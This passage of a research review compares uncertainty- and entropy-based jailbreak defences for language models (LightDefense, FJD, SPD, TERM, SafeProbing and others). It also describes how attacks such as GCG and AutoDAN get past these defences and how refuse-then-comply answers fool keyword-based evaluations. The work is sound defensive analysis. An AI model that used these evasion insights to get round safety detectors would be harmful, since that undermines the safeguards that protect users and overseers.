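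Yang and colleagues also compare two similar prompts. "Give me a guide to create news" has an uncertainty of 0.76, while a request for a guide to creating *fake* news, followed by a GCG suffix, has an uncertainty of 0.32. They take this as evidence that harm lowers uncertainty even when the phrasing is similar. But the second prompt adds both the word "fake" and the gibberish suffix, and either could have lowered the uncertainty. Testing the fake-news request without the suffix, and the harmless request with it, would have separated their effects.

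A plausible reason harmful prompts make the model more certain is mainly that refusals are repetitive, rather than that the prompts are clearly worded. If a model answers five versions of a request with some form of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the answers are nearly identical and the uncertainty is low. Five answers to a request for travel tips will differ much more. The uncertainty score could then be an indirect measure of whether the model is already refusing, and it would correlate with toxicity because models refuse toxic requests more often.

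This would work well on plain harmful requests, which need little extra defence, but less well on successful jailbreaks. In tests by Xu and colleagues, paraphrasing alone cut the success rate of GCG prompts on Vicuna from 100% to 20%. Suppose the original prompt gets a harmful answer and four out of five paraphrases get refusals. The original answer resembles few of the others, so the uncertainty is high and LightDefense stays off even though the jailbreak has succeeded.

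LightDefense nevertheless reduced GCG's success to 0% on Vicuna, so this can't have happened often in the experiments. The perturbations may have been too mild to break the attacks, or jailbroken answers may be repetitive too, since many begin with the same agreeable phrase and restate the request. The published results pool the harmful prompts. Separate scores for successful jailbreaks, failed jailbreaks and harmful requests that the model refuses would show which explanation is right.

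### Answers that refuse and then comply

Both methods change only the first two or three tokens, and both research teams count an attack as a failure if the answer contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals. This test is generous to these defences. LightDefense promotes openings such as "Sorry" and "As a responsible", which are on the list used to evaluate it, so it can pass by forcing those words, whatever the model writes afterwards.

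The model sometimes writes something harmful after refusing. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses, or 12%, the model first rejected the request and then agreed to it. They describe such cases as rare, but 12% is higher than most of the success rates reported for SafeDecoding on Vicuna. Yang and colleagues give an example of Vicuna with LightDefense responding to a GCG prompt for a tutorial on identity theft. The answer includes the phrase "cannot assist with such content", but then offers a tutorial on how to structure content about identity theft. The keyword test would count this answer as a refusal because it contains "I cannot".

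Harm ratings give some idea of how much harm the keyword test misses. On Guanaco, SafeDecoding reduced DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2%, as measured by the keyword test. GPT-4's average harm rating for the same attack fell only from 4.34 to 2.54, on a scale where 1 means no harm, so many of the answers counted as refusals must have contained content that GPT-4 rated as harmful. The two measures agree much better for Vicuna, whose average harm rating under SafeDecoding was between 1.08 and 1.34 on the five attacks in the table above.

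The keyword list can also make a defence look worse than it is. Yang and colleagues use the same list to decide whether the model has answered a harmless prompt, and the list includes the single word "illegal". In their example of a helpful reply, the question is why hacking into a government database is illegal, and the answer begins with the explanation that such hacking "is illegal because it involves unauthorized access". If the test matches single words literally, it would count this reply as a refusal.

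To handle answers that change partway through, Yang and colleagues propose checking the token distribution throughout the answer. If it crossed the line that separates safe from unsafe openings in their two-dimensional plot, the software would go back and strengthen the refusal. They don't report testing this, and the line was fitted to the first few tokens, where the difference between refusing and complying is unusually clear. *Align in Depth* (2025) addresses the same weakness by training the model to recover after it has produced several harmful tokens, and reports low or near-zero success rates for six attacks on two models. But this requires retraining the model, and the main attraction of LightDefense is that a developer can add it without doing so.

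## Fourth view: the signal lies inside the network and in how it changes over time

FJD, SPD, SENTRY and CPD use the model's token probabilities, and LightDefense compares the model's answers, so all five detect attacks using only the network's output. Inside the network, each token passes through a stack of layers (32 in the 8B Llama models), and every layer adds an update to a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The model computes its logits from the hidden state that leaves the last layer. According to the fourth view, detectors should look for jailbreaks before this final step, or track the signal across several positions in the text instead of measuring it at one.

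The argument for looking inside the network is that the last layers specialise in choosing the next word. Halfway up the network, the hidden state might encode that a request is dangerous, even when that doesn't affect whether the next word is "the" or "a". The argument for tracking the signal over time is that a jailbroken answer can open with a harmless introduction and reach the dangerous part several sentences later. A method can be based on either argument alone.

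### Entropy partway up the network

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tested the argument about place with a technique called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the step that normally turns the last hidden state into logits:

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

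Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the model's own matrix for converting hidden states into logits. The result approximates the token distribution the model would give if its computation ended at layer $\ell$. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is distorted, because training fits $W_U$ to the last layer and not to the middle ones.

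They computed the entropy of this distribution at every token of the prompt and called the resulting sequence an entropy trace. In a single pass over the prompt, they recorded traces at eight evenly spaced layers, including the first and last. They hypothesized that whether entropy rises or falls along the prompt matters more than its average level.

Take an invented trace of four tokens with entropies of 5.0, 4.2, 4.6 and 3.1. Kendall's tau compares every pair of tokens:

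$$\tau = \frac{\text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Entropy rises from the second token to the third and falls in the other five of the six pairs, so tau is $(1-5)/6 = -0.67$. A steady fall would give −1 and a steady rise +1. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the entropies' ranks and the token positions, which is −0.8 here. The third measure, monotonicity, uses only neighbouring tokens. It is the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model, which is down for Llama and Qwen but up for Gemma. Two of the three steps in the example go down, so monotonicity would be 0.67 for Llama or Qwen.

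Monotonicity and tau can indicate opposite trends. In the trace 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, four of the five steps go down, but tau is +0.2 because the second half is higher than the first.

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which are collections of dangerous requests. The benign prompts came from UltraChat, which contains everyday conversations, and from the harmless part of the WildJailbreak dataset. The table gives the AUROC for each of the six pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B, at a layer about 69% of the way up each network.

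| Benign / harmful prompts | Monotonicity: Llama | Monotonicity: Qwen | Monotonicity: Gemma | Tau: Llama | Tau: Qwen | Tau: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat / AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| UltraChat / HarmBench | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.760 | 0.798 |
| UltraChat / StrongREJECT | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.704 | 0.713 | 0.541 | 0.643 |
| WildJailbreak / AdvBench | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.901 | 0.894 |
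| WildJailbreak / HarmBench | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.780 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.884 |
| WildJailbreak / StrongREJECT | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.801 | 0.816 | 0.656 | 0.752 |
| Mean | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |

Rho is within about 0.01 of tau on average. On Llama and Qwen, monotonicity performs far better than either, so the useful signal in those models seems to be how often entropy drops from one token to the next, more than any overall decline along the prompt.

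These are high scores for a method that trains no classifier, although it does need labelled prompts to find each model's harmful direction. The scores are slightly inflated because Nikolenko and colleagues report results at the depth that did best on average across the three models.

The evidence that the middle of the network is a better place to look than the end is mixed:

| Measure | Llama: 69% depth | Llama: last layer | Qwen: 69% depth | Qwen: last layer | Gemma: 69% depth | Gemma: last layer |
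|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.865 | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.759 | 0.567 |
| Tau | 0.798 | 0.718 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 0.458 |
| Mean entropy | 0.663 | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.919 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

At the last layer, the trend measures are close to chance on Gemma but lose only about 0.01 on Qwen. On Llama they drop clearly at the end, but monotonicity works almost equally well at every recorded layer from 4 to 26, so the signal is hardly specific to the middle layers.

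The last row fits least well with the argument that the signal lies inside the network. Nikolenko and colleagues describe averages over the prompt as weak, which is true at 69% depth on Llama and Gemma. But at the last layer, where the logit lens comes closest to the model's real output distribution, mean entropy scores 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen. These figures may be inflated, because the appendix they come from seems to score each measure in whichever direction gives the higher result for each pair of datasets. It gives Gemma's last-layer tau as 0.553, not 0.458. Even so, a defender using Llama or Qwen might get most of the benefit without reading the network's inner layers.

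It is also unclear whether the experiment detected jailbreaks. The harmful class consists of plain harmful requests, with no role-play, cipher or optimised suffix around them, and Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the models answered them. Rubenbauer and colleagues found that plain harmful requests and jailbreaks had quite different effects on token uncertainty, so success at detecting one doesn't carry over to the other. The Llama and Gemma files listed in the paper also appear to be base models, which have no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, though the Qwen file has the name of Qwen's post-trained release. The results show that entropy traces differ between harmful and ordinary requests, but the difference disappears when the benign prompts resemble harmful ones.

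The method needs white-box access. It runs the model only once, but it adds computation because it also multiplies by $W_U$ at every token for each recorded layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, $W_U$ has about 525 million entries, so recording eight layers adds roughly 60% to the computation needed to process the prompt. Using only the best layer would add about 8%.

### A probe that predicts how answers would differ

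Semantic entropy, which other researchers developed to detect made-up answers, separates doubt about compliance from doubt about wording. The model answers the same prompt several times, and software groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model complies all ten times, opening five answers with "Sure", three with "Certainly" and two with "Of course". The entropy of the openings is 1.49 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers have the same meaning. If the model complied five times and refused five times, giving two equal groups, the semantic entropy would be 1 bit.

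Answering every prompt ten times would take far too much computation for a lightweight defence. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) therefore samples responses only during training. It clusters the model's responses to each training prompt and computes a "safety-aware" entropy score from the clusters. It then uses these scores to train a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to predict jailbreak risk. In use, the probe needs one forward pass and predicts the risk before the model writes anything.

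The safety weighting is presumably there because ordinary semantic entropy is zero both when a model always refuses and when it always complies, and a detector has to tell those two cases apart.

On Llama 3.2 3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts, the best probes combined hidden states from several layers and reached an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%. Labelling every prompt harmful would have given an accuracy of 58%. Yigit and colleagues estimate that the probes need a hundredth of the computation that defences based on repeated sampling do.

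The probe uses hidden states rather than the output distribution, so it can predict something closer to what a defender wants to know, which is whether the model might comply. It requires white-box access and a large set of prompts, each with several sampled answers, and another model would need its own probe. High accuracy also doesn't prove that the probe detects uncertainty. Hidden states also encode a prompt's topic, so if dangerous topics tend to have distinctive scores, the probe could predict the scores from the topic alone.

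*Before the Last Token* documents another weakness of probes that read the end of the prompt. On three instruction-tuned models, probes trained on plain harmful and benign prompts caught most plain harmful requests but missed many jailbreaks. The jailbreaks did leave a signal that a probe could detect, but it was spread over earlier tokens of the prompt, and the final hidden state didn't capture it. A high score on plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a probe can detect jailbreaks.

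### TERM: attention entropy and a reversed layer

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, use a different kind of entropy and keep measuring it while the model writes its answer. When a layer updates a token's hidden state, it draws on the text so far. Each of its attention heads gives the tokens in that text weights that add up to one. Attention entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its weights $p_i$ over $K$ tokens:

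$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

This formula applies token entropy to attention weights and divides by $\ln K$ so that the maximum is one. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.68.

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, while attention entropy measures how widely it spreads its attention over the words already there. The two can vary independently. For example, a model completing a familiar phrase may spread its attention widely and still be almost certain of the next word.

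TERM turns attention entropy into an intervention in four steps:

1. It averages the attention entropy at one chosen layer over the last part of the prompt. This is the baseline.
2. At each step of the answer, it takes the average over the most recent tokens and subtracts the baseline and a small margin.
3. It divides the difference by the typical size of recent differences and converts the result to an activation $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1.
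4. It blends the activation into a running signal $C_t$, which sets a multiplier $\omega_t$:

$$C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \text{clip}(1 - \beta C_t,\, -1,\, 1)$$

The multiplier scales the update that the layer adds to the hidden states of the last few tokens. At 1 the layer works normally, at 0 the tokens effectively skip it, and at −1 the model subtracts the update instead of adding it. The method does not use a classifier to decide whether the prompt is an attack, or push the hidden state in a direction chosen in advance.

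For Llama 3.1 8B, Dang and colleagues use $\rho = 0.5$ and $\beta = 9$. A single full activation followed by none then has this effect:

| Step | Activation | Running signal | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.72 |

One activation can completely reverse the layer for two steps. The size of the rise in entropy hardly matters, because at the first step the "typical size" comes from that step's difference alone. Any rise above the margin then gives an activation of almost exactly 1, unless the rise is small enough to fall below a numerical floor. In practice, TERM works much like a switch, as LightDefense does.

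The main tests used seven types of attack, including GCG, AutoDAN, Cipher, translated requests and a role-play called AIM. GPT-4o judged the responses. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts refused, averaged over XSTest and a similar set called OKTest. The strongest competitor, AdaSteer, pushes hidden states along precomputed directions for refusal and harmfulness. Each cell gives the result with no defence, with AdaSteer and with TERM.

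| Model | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% / 91.9% / 97.0% | 5.6% / 2.1% / 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% / 91.7% / 98.4% | 5.0% / 8.9% / 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% / 85.9% / 89.3% | 13.7% / 7.2% / 6.8% |

Few defences reduce both kinds of error. The quality of general answers stayed about the same, with win rates between 48.8% and 51.9% against the undefended models. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 2.7 points for Llama, 3.8 for Qwen and less than 0.1 for Gemma. With TERM, Llama ran at 94% of its undefended speed.

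The gains vary much more across the newer Qwen3 models. The share of attacks blocked rose from 44.6% to 87.0% on the 1.7B version, but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on the 8B version. On the 14B version it rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, while over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison on that model, TERM stopped 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously worked and let through 8.6% that the undefended model had blocked. This is consistent with TERM disturbing the model's computation in a way that usually, but not always, helps.

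Removing parts of TERM on Llama shows which of them matter:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.0% | 1.4% |
| Multiplier never below 0 | 41.7% | 3.3% |
| No scaling by typical size | 40.9% | 4.6% |
| No baseline from the prompt | 93.7% | 77.8% |
| No accumulation | 94.0% | 83.4% |

The defence depends on reversing the layer. Weakening it, or even skipping it, does almost nothing. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) had more success with skipping, but used classifiers on internal values to choose which layers to skip. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B stripped of its safety mechanisms, the method blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved the model's behaviour on 94% of benign prompts.

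The last two rows suggest that TERM's entropy signal keeps it from refusing harmless requests. But it is hard to see why removing accumulation would push over-refusal above 80%, unless that version differed in some other way. Over-refusal on XSTest was still 2.4% when $\rho$ was reduced from 0.5 to 0.3, which makes earlier values fade from the signal faster.

### Does attention entropy detect attacks?

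Dang and colleagues also compared several signals as detectors, with the intervention switched off, on 1,950 attack runs and 1,650 harmless ones across the three main models. They set each alarm threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless training runs over 32 steps. The table shows the share of attacks flagged by each step, where step 1 comes before the first token of the answer.

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 32 |
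|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Next-token entropy | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| One minus the top token's probability | 2.7% | 4.9% | 14.8% |

This is the most direct evidence against looking for the signal in the output distribution, but the test puts token probabilities at a disadvantage. Even a harmless answer usually contains a few words that are hard to predict. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those words over 32 steps will also miss a moderate drop in confidence at the first token, which is the drop FJD uses to detect jailbreaks. FJD also adds an instruction to the prompt, and this test had none. The comparison supports monitoring attention entropy throughout an answer, but it is weaker evidence about a detector that reads one position.

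The running signal $C_t$, which controls the intervention, gave a more puzzling result. When Dang and colleagues treated high values of $C_t$ as a sign of attack, they caught almost no attacks. When they chose the direction that fit the data, they flagged 64.9% by step 4 and 77.3% by step 32. High values therefore didn't single out attacks, yet TERM intervenes when the signal is high. The monitored version differed slightly from the defence, with no margin and different layers. Harmless runs may also reach the maximum so often that no threshold could separate the attacks from them.

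TERM's low over-refusal must then come at least partly from the reversal affecting different prompts differently. Dang and colleagues found some support for this, since similar values of $C_t$ could move the hidden state towards refusal on one prompt and away from it on another. They therefore call $C_t$ a control signal rather than a label of harmfulness. Their results are good evidence that the intervention works on several models, but they do not establish why it works.

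TERM needs no training, but it requires access to a model's attention weights and the ability to change its hidden states. A developer also has to choose a layer for each model. Dang and colleagues chose theirs by checking where attention entropy best separated harmful requests from mathematics problems, so setting up TERM still requires labelled prompts.

### A test sentence in the middle of the answer

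Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, accept the argument about timing but not the one about place. They noticed that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a disclaimer. Their method, SafeProbing, tests at random points whether a disclaimer would fit what the model has written so far. The software temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" and measures how well the model predicts "illegal and unethical" as the continuation:

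$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(d_i \mid \text{prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is"}, d_{<i})$$

Here $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low value means the model assigns those words a high probability. If the value falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.14, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

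SafeProbing thus still uses token probabilities, but it asks about one particular continuation instead of measuring uncertainty in general.

In one example, a jailbreak obtains a guide to identity theft:

| Point in the answer | Score | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 4.37 | 0.01 |
| Gathering personal details | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Finding stolen data | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Closing remarks on prevention | 5.29 | 0.01 |

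The beginning and the end both look harmless by this measure. The effect extends beyond one example. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that builds up a library of strategies. On Qwen2.5 7B, 26.7% of its attacks were blocked with no defence. Checking only the finished answer raised this to only 28.8%, while checking at 5% of the steps raised it to 93.1% and checking at 20% raised it to 96.0%.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven attacks, including AutoDAN, PAIR and ReNeLLM (which rewrites a request and hides it in another task), each on the 520 requests in AdvBench. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the outputs. On average, SafeProbing blocked 95.1% of attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 31.0% for the undefended model and 85.5% for the best competing defence. On Mistral 7B it blocked 98.2%, compared with 12.3% for the undefended model and 93.6% for the best competing defence. It wrongly refused 18 of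 the harmless XSTest prompts on Qwen (about 7%) and 11 on Mistral (about 4%).

Those figures come from a version with extra training. Zhao and colleagues made small additions to a copy of the model so that the disclaimer became more likely after harmful answers and less likely after harmless ones. They used about 1,000 examples, some of them only to keep the copy's general behaviour stable. The copy checks the answers that the original model writes.

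The method is still strong without training. Across three of the attacks, it blocked an average of 90.3% of attempts on Qwen and 87.4% on Mistral, compared with 93.1% and 97.8% after training. It refused 23 of the XSTest prompts on Qwen and 17 on Mistral. The main exception was the DRA attack, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a smaller set of requests, the untrained version blocked only 48% of DRA attacks and the trained version blocked 75%.

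Zhao and colleagues interpret the signal as "safety-awareness" that the model suppresses to keep writing fluently. A simpler explanation is that pretraining data contains many descriptions of crimes next to words such as "illegal", so a model could assign the disclaimer a high probability without any conflict over whether to comply. This would also explain why the method works so well on Mistral, which has weak safety training. SafeProbing may therefore work without the tendency to refuse that the first view requires.

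The score depends heavily on the exact phrase used. During AutoDAN attacks on the untrained Qwen model, the median score was 0.35 for "illegal and unethical", 2.15 for "against the law" and 4.41 for "not allowed and harmful". With a threshold of 2.0, a detector using the second phrase would miss more than half of these attacks, and one using the third would miss nearly all. A developer would have to recheck the phrase and the threshold for each model, and probably for each language.

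Answers took 1.48 times as long when SafeProbing checked 20% of the steps and 1.12 times as long when it checked 5%. The untrained version only needs to add text and read the probabilities of chosen words, so it can run without access to hidden states. The trained version needs the model's weights.

SafeProbing's stopping rule may be too simple for long answers, because a single low score ends the answer. With checks at 20% of the steps, a 1,000-token answer has about 200 chances to set off a false alarm. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with probes that monitor answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Existing probes often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so they raise false alarms when sensitive terms appear in harmless contexts. The team instead trains its probes to require consistent evidence from several tokens. *TrajGuard*, which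 follows hidden states during the answer, also waits until the risk stays high across a sliding window before it runs a further check. It reports an average defence rate of 95% against 12 attacks. SafeProbing could also require several low scores. In the identity-theft example, three readings in a row were below 0.25, so a stricter rule would still have caught it.

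## Do jailbreaks raise or lower uncertainty?

FJD, SPD and SENTRY treat lower model certainty as a sign of attack, while LightDefense treats higher certainty as the sign. Nikolenko and colleagues found that entropy trends downward on harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but upward in Gemma. Part of this conflict arises because the methods measure different quantities. The rest is harder to explain, because jailbreaks can raise first-token confidence in some models and lower it in others.

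### Three measures that can disagree about one prompt

Suppose that after a jailbreak, a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.55 and "I", as in "I cannot", a probability of 0.45. The first-token entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), almost the maximum for two tokens. If the software always picks the most probable token, and rewording the prompt barely changes the probabilities, every version of the prompt gets a similar compliant answer. FJD would then measure low confidence, but LightDefense would measure little disagreement between answers.

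Now suppose that "Sure" has a probability of 0.95, but the attack is so fragile that most rewordings get a refusal. The first-token entropy drops to 0.20 nats and the disagreement between answers rises, the reverse of the previous case, though both measures are correct.

The trend in entropy along a prompt is also different from its average. A hypothetical trace of 5, 4, 3 and 2 falls but averages 3.5, while a trace of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 rises but averages 1.3. A downward trend in Llama therefore doesn't mean that harmful prompts make Llama more certain overall. Nikolenko and colleagues also warn that prompt length, tokenisation and ordinary ambiguity in language all affect the entropies they measure.

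The studies differ in their prompts as well as their measures. Yang and colleagues correlated uncertainty with the harmfulness of a query, whereas Rubenbauer and colleagues separated plainly harmful requests from jailbreaks. On Llama 2, the SENTRY score was lowest for plainly harmful requests and highest for jailbreaks. If most of the harmful queries behind the LightDefense correlation were refused, both findings could hold for the same model, with uncertainty low when it refuses a plainly harmful request and high when it responds to a jailbreak. This is an inference, and the Vicuna results don't support it, since the score for plainly harmful requests was slightly higher than for benign ones.

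### One measure, opposite directions

The experiments by Chen and colleagues are the best place to check whether findings really conflict, because they apply one measure to many models and attacks. The table gives the AUROC of first-token confidence without FJD's added instruction, treating low confidence as the sign of an attack. MAC is a variant of GCG that adds momentum to the search. Gaps in the table mark combinations of model and attack with no usable result.

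| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Guanaco 7B | Guanaco 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| MAC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| AutoDAN | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AdvPrompter | – | – | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cipher | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| PAIR | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | – |

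On AutoDAN, the AUROC is 0.887 for Llama 2 7B, 0.171 for Vicuna 7B and 0.047 for Vicuna 13B. The 0.047 is a strong signal in the opposite direction, because in about 95% of pairs the model was more confident after the attack than after the benign prompt. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.953, higher than the 0.887 for Llama 2 7B.

Reversing the score would outperform the full FJD method in some cases. For GCG on Vicuna 7B, reversed first-token confidence has an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.725 for FJD. The reversal also appears without the tuned temperature, so the temperature isn't the cause.

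Chen and colleagues' general claim is that jailbreaks make models less confident, though they mention that AutoDAN produces higher confidence than benign prompts on some models. The three causes they suggest (captured attention, leftover resistance and unfamiliar text) all predict a drop in confidence, and none of them explains the results on Vicuna.

Llama 2 is the only model whose uncertainty shifts in a consistent direction across attacks. Of the 22 AUROCs on Vicuna and Guanaco, ten are below 0.5 and twelve are above. On Vicuna 13B, the AUROC ranges from 0.05 for AutoDAN to 0.90 for AdvPrompter. GCG and MAC are closely related attacks, but their AUROCs on Guanaco 13B are 0.63 and 0.14.

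### Does partial success explain it?

One possible explanation is that these attacks differ in how completely they succeed. If a jailbreak only half succeeds, refusal and compliance compete for the first token. If it fully succeeds, compliance takes nearly all the probability. With one opening for each outcome and a probability $q$ of compliance, the entropy is

$$H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

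If a model is equally likely to comply or refuse, the entropy of that choice is 0.69 nats. If an attack raises the probability of complying to 0.95, the entropy falls to 0.20 nats. Entropy is also low when an attack fails completely, because the model is then almost certain to refuse. It is high only when an attack leaves both outcomes fairly likely.

Success rates on the two models fit this account fairly well. Yang and colleagues report that, without defences, AutoDAN and GCG both succeeded far more often on Vicuna 7B than on Llama 2 7B, where AutoDAN almost always failed. Chen and colleagues used different attack prompts, so the comparison is loose. Also, frequent failure would predict hesitation only if most of the failures were near misses, where refusal has a probability of perhaps 0.6 rather than 0.99.

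Hand-written attacks are a more specific test because some of them dictate the opening words of the answer. On Vicuna 7B, first-token confidence had AUROCs of 0.03 and 0.17 on two such attacks, so the model was usually more certain than after a benign prompt. The AUROC was 0.85 on an attack that used Base64. On Llama 2 7B, the same two attacks with dictated openings had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.90, as we would expect if the model's refusal training competed with the instruction.

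Another result from Chen and colleagues supports this. When they averaged confidence over up to ten tokens instead of using just one, detection of AutoDAN got worse on all three 7B models. After the "Sure" in AutoDAN's stock opening, the next few words are easy to predict, and any uncertainty about whether to comply would already be resolved.

*DualSentinel* (2026) describes a stronger version of this effect, an "entropy lull", in which entropy stays low and steady for a stretch after an attack takes control of the output. This supports the idea that coercion can make a model more certain. However, the method detects attacks that force a particular output, whereas a jailbreak usually does not dictate the exact wording of the harmful answer.

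Guanaco is the main problem for the partial-success account. Like Vicuna, it learned to chat from example conversations, without the dedicated safety training that Llama 2 received. GCG gives 0.96 on Guanaco 7B but 0.03 on Vicuna 7B, although the two models should behave alike if weak refusal training were enough to make successful attacks look confident. The two attacks that dictate an opening give 0.98 and 0.92 on Guanaco 7B, close to the results on Llama 2. Guanaco may be uncertain because it follows such instructions unreliably, but that would be uncertainty about wording rather than leftover refusal.

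Dictating how a response opens may also be enough to raise Vicuna's confidence, even when the opening doesn't commit the model to complying. One hand-written attack, judging by its name, dictates only a greeting. Its AUROC on Vicuna 7B is 0.34, which means the model is usually more confident after this attack than after a benign prompt.

### Successful attacks with high entropy

The data behind SPD seem to contradict the account. Candogan and colleagues kept only successful attacks, and still found higher first-token entropy after them than after benign prompts. If success concentrates probability on compliance, the entropy should have been low.

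However, they generated the answers at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. An attack that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.51 therefore works every time, just like one that gives it 0.99. The label "successful" doesn't distinguish attacks that succeed narrowly from those that succeed by a wide margin.

The way they collected the attacks may also have favoured ones that only narrowly succeeded. They reused some suffixes on several requests, so their 2,042 GCG prompts contained only 551 different suffixes. They also transferred some attacks between models. A suffix optimised for one request probably works less completely on another. Chen and colleagues ran GCG to produce individual prompts for each model, which might explain some of the difference. This is a guess, since neither study reports how probable the attacks made compliance.

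A second discrepancy is harder to dismiss because it concerns the same attack and model. Chen and colleagues found that AutoDAN made Vicuna 13B unusually confident. If the model was confident in "Sure" as its first token, an SPD detector trained on AutoDAN might be expected to flag harmless answers that begin with "Sure, here is". The detector flagged almost none of them in the control experiment by Candogan and colleagues. Either the two sets of AutoDAN prompts affected the model differently, or SPD relies on the less likely tokens, which first-token confidence does not measure.

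### The benign prompts matter too

Partial success can't settle the direction alone, because "more certain" always means more certain than after a benign prompt. If $H_c$ is the entropy among compliant openings and $H_r$ the entropy among refusals, and no token can begin both, the total is

$$H = H(q) + q\,H_c + (1-q)\,H_r$$

A benign prompt has a $q$ close to 1, so almost all of its entropy comes from $H_c$, the number of ways a helpful answer could begin. The invented cases below show how large this effect can be.

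| Prompt | First-token probabilities | Confidence | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, predictable opening | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Benign, varied openings | four at 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Jailbreak, half successful | 0.50 comply, 0.50 refuse | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Jailbreak, fully successful, one opening | 0.95 comply, 0.05 refuse | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Jailbreak, fully successful, three openings | three at 0.32 comply, 0.05 refuse | 0.32 | 1.24 |

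All three jailbreaks make the model less certain than the predictable benign prompt does, but more certain than the varied one does. The direction can therefore reverse when the benign prompt changes, even if the attack works equally well.

This could explain much of the difference between Llama 2 and Vicuna. Llama 2 can be almost certain of its first token even after a benign prompt, so almost any disturbance lowers its confidence. If Vicuna's benign answers open in more varied ways, an attack that makes it start with "Sure" would raise its confidence. Guanaco would fit too if its benign openings were as predictable as Llama 2's, but we can't tell from the published AUROCs, which depend only on the order of the scores.

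### Choosing the direction in advance

A defender has to decide in advance whether high or low uncertainty counts as suspicious, and a wrong choice is worse than having no detector. For example, at the operating point Chen and colleagues report for AutoDAN on Vicuna 13B, a detector based on first-token confidence flagged 95% of benign prompts and 3% of attacks.

A developer can set the direction by testing known attacks on the model, as Nikolenko and colleagues do with held-out data. They warn that further fine-tuning may change the direction, so a developer may have to estimate it again. For first-token confidence, the right direction can also differ between attacks. Reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.83 for AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B, but the same reversed score gives only 0.15 for AdvPrompter.

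FJD adds an instruction to try to make jailbreaks shift uncertainty in a chosen direction, instead of measuring which way they shift it. This works well for AutoDAN on Vicuna 13B, where the AUROC rises from 0.05 to 0.94. But for AdvPrompter on the same model, the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.72, so the instruction can weaken a signal that was already in the right direction.

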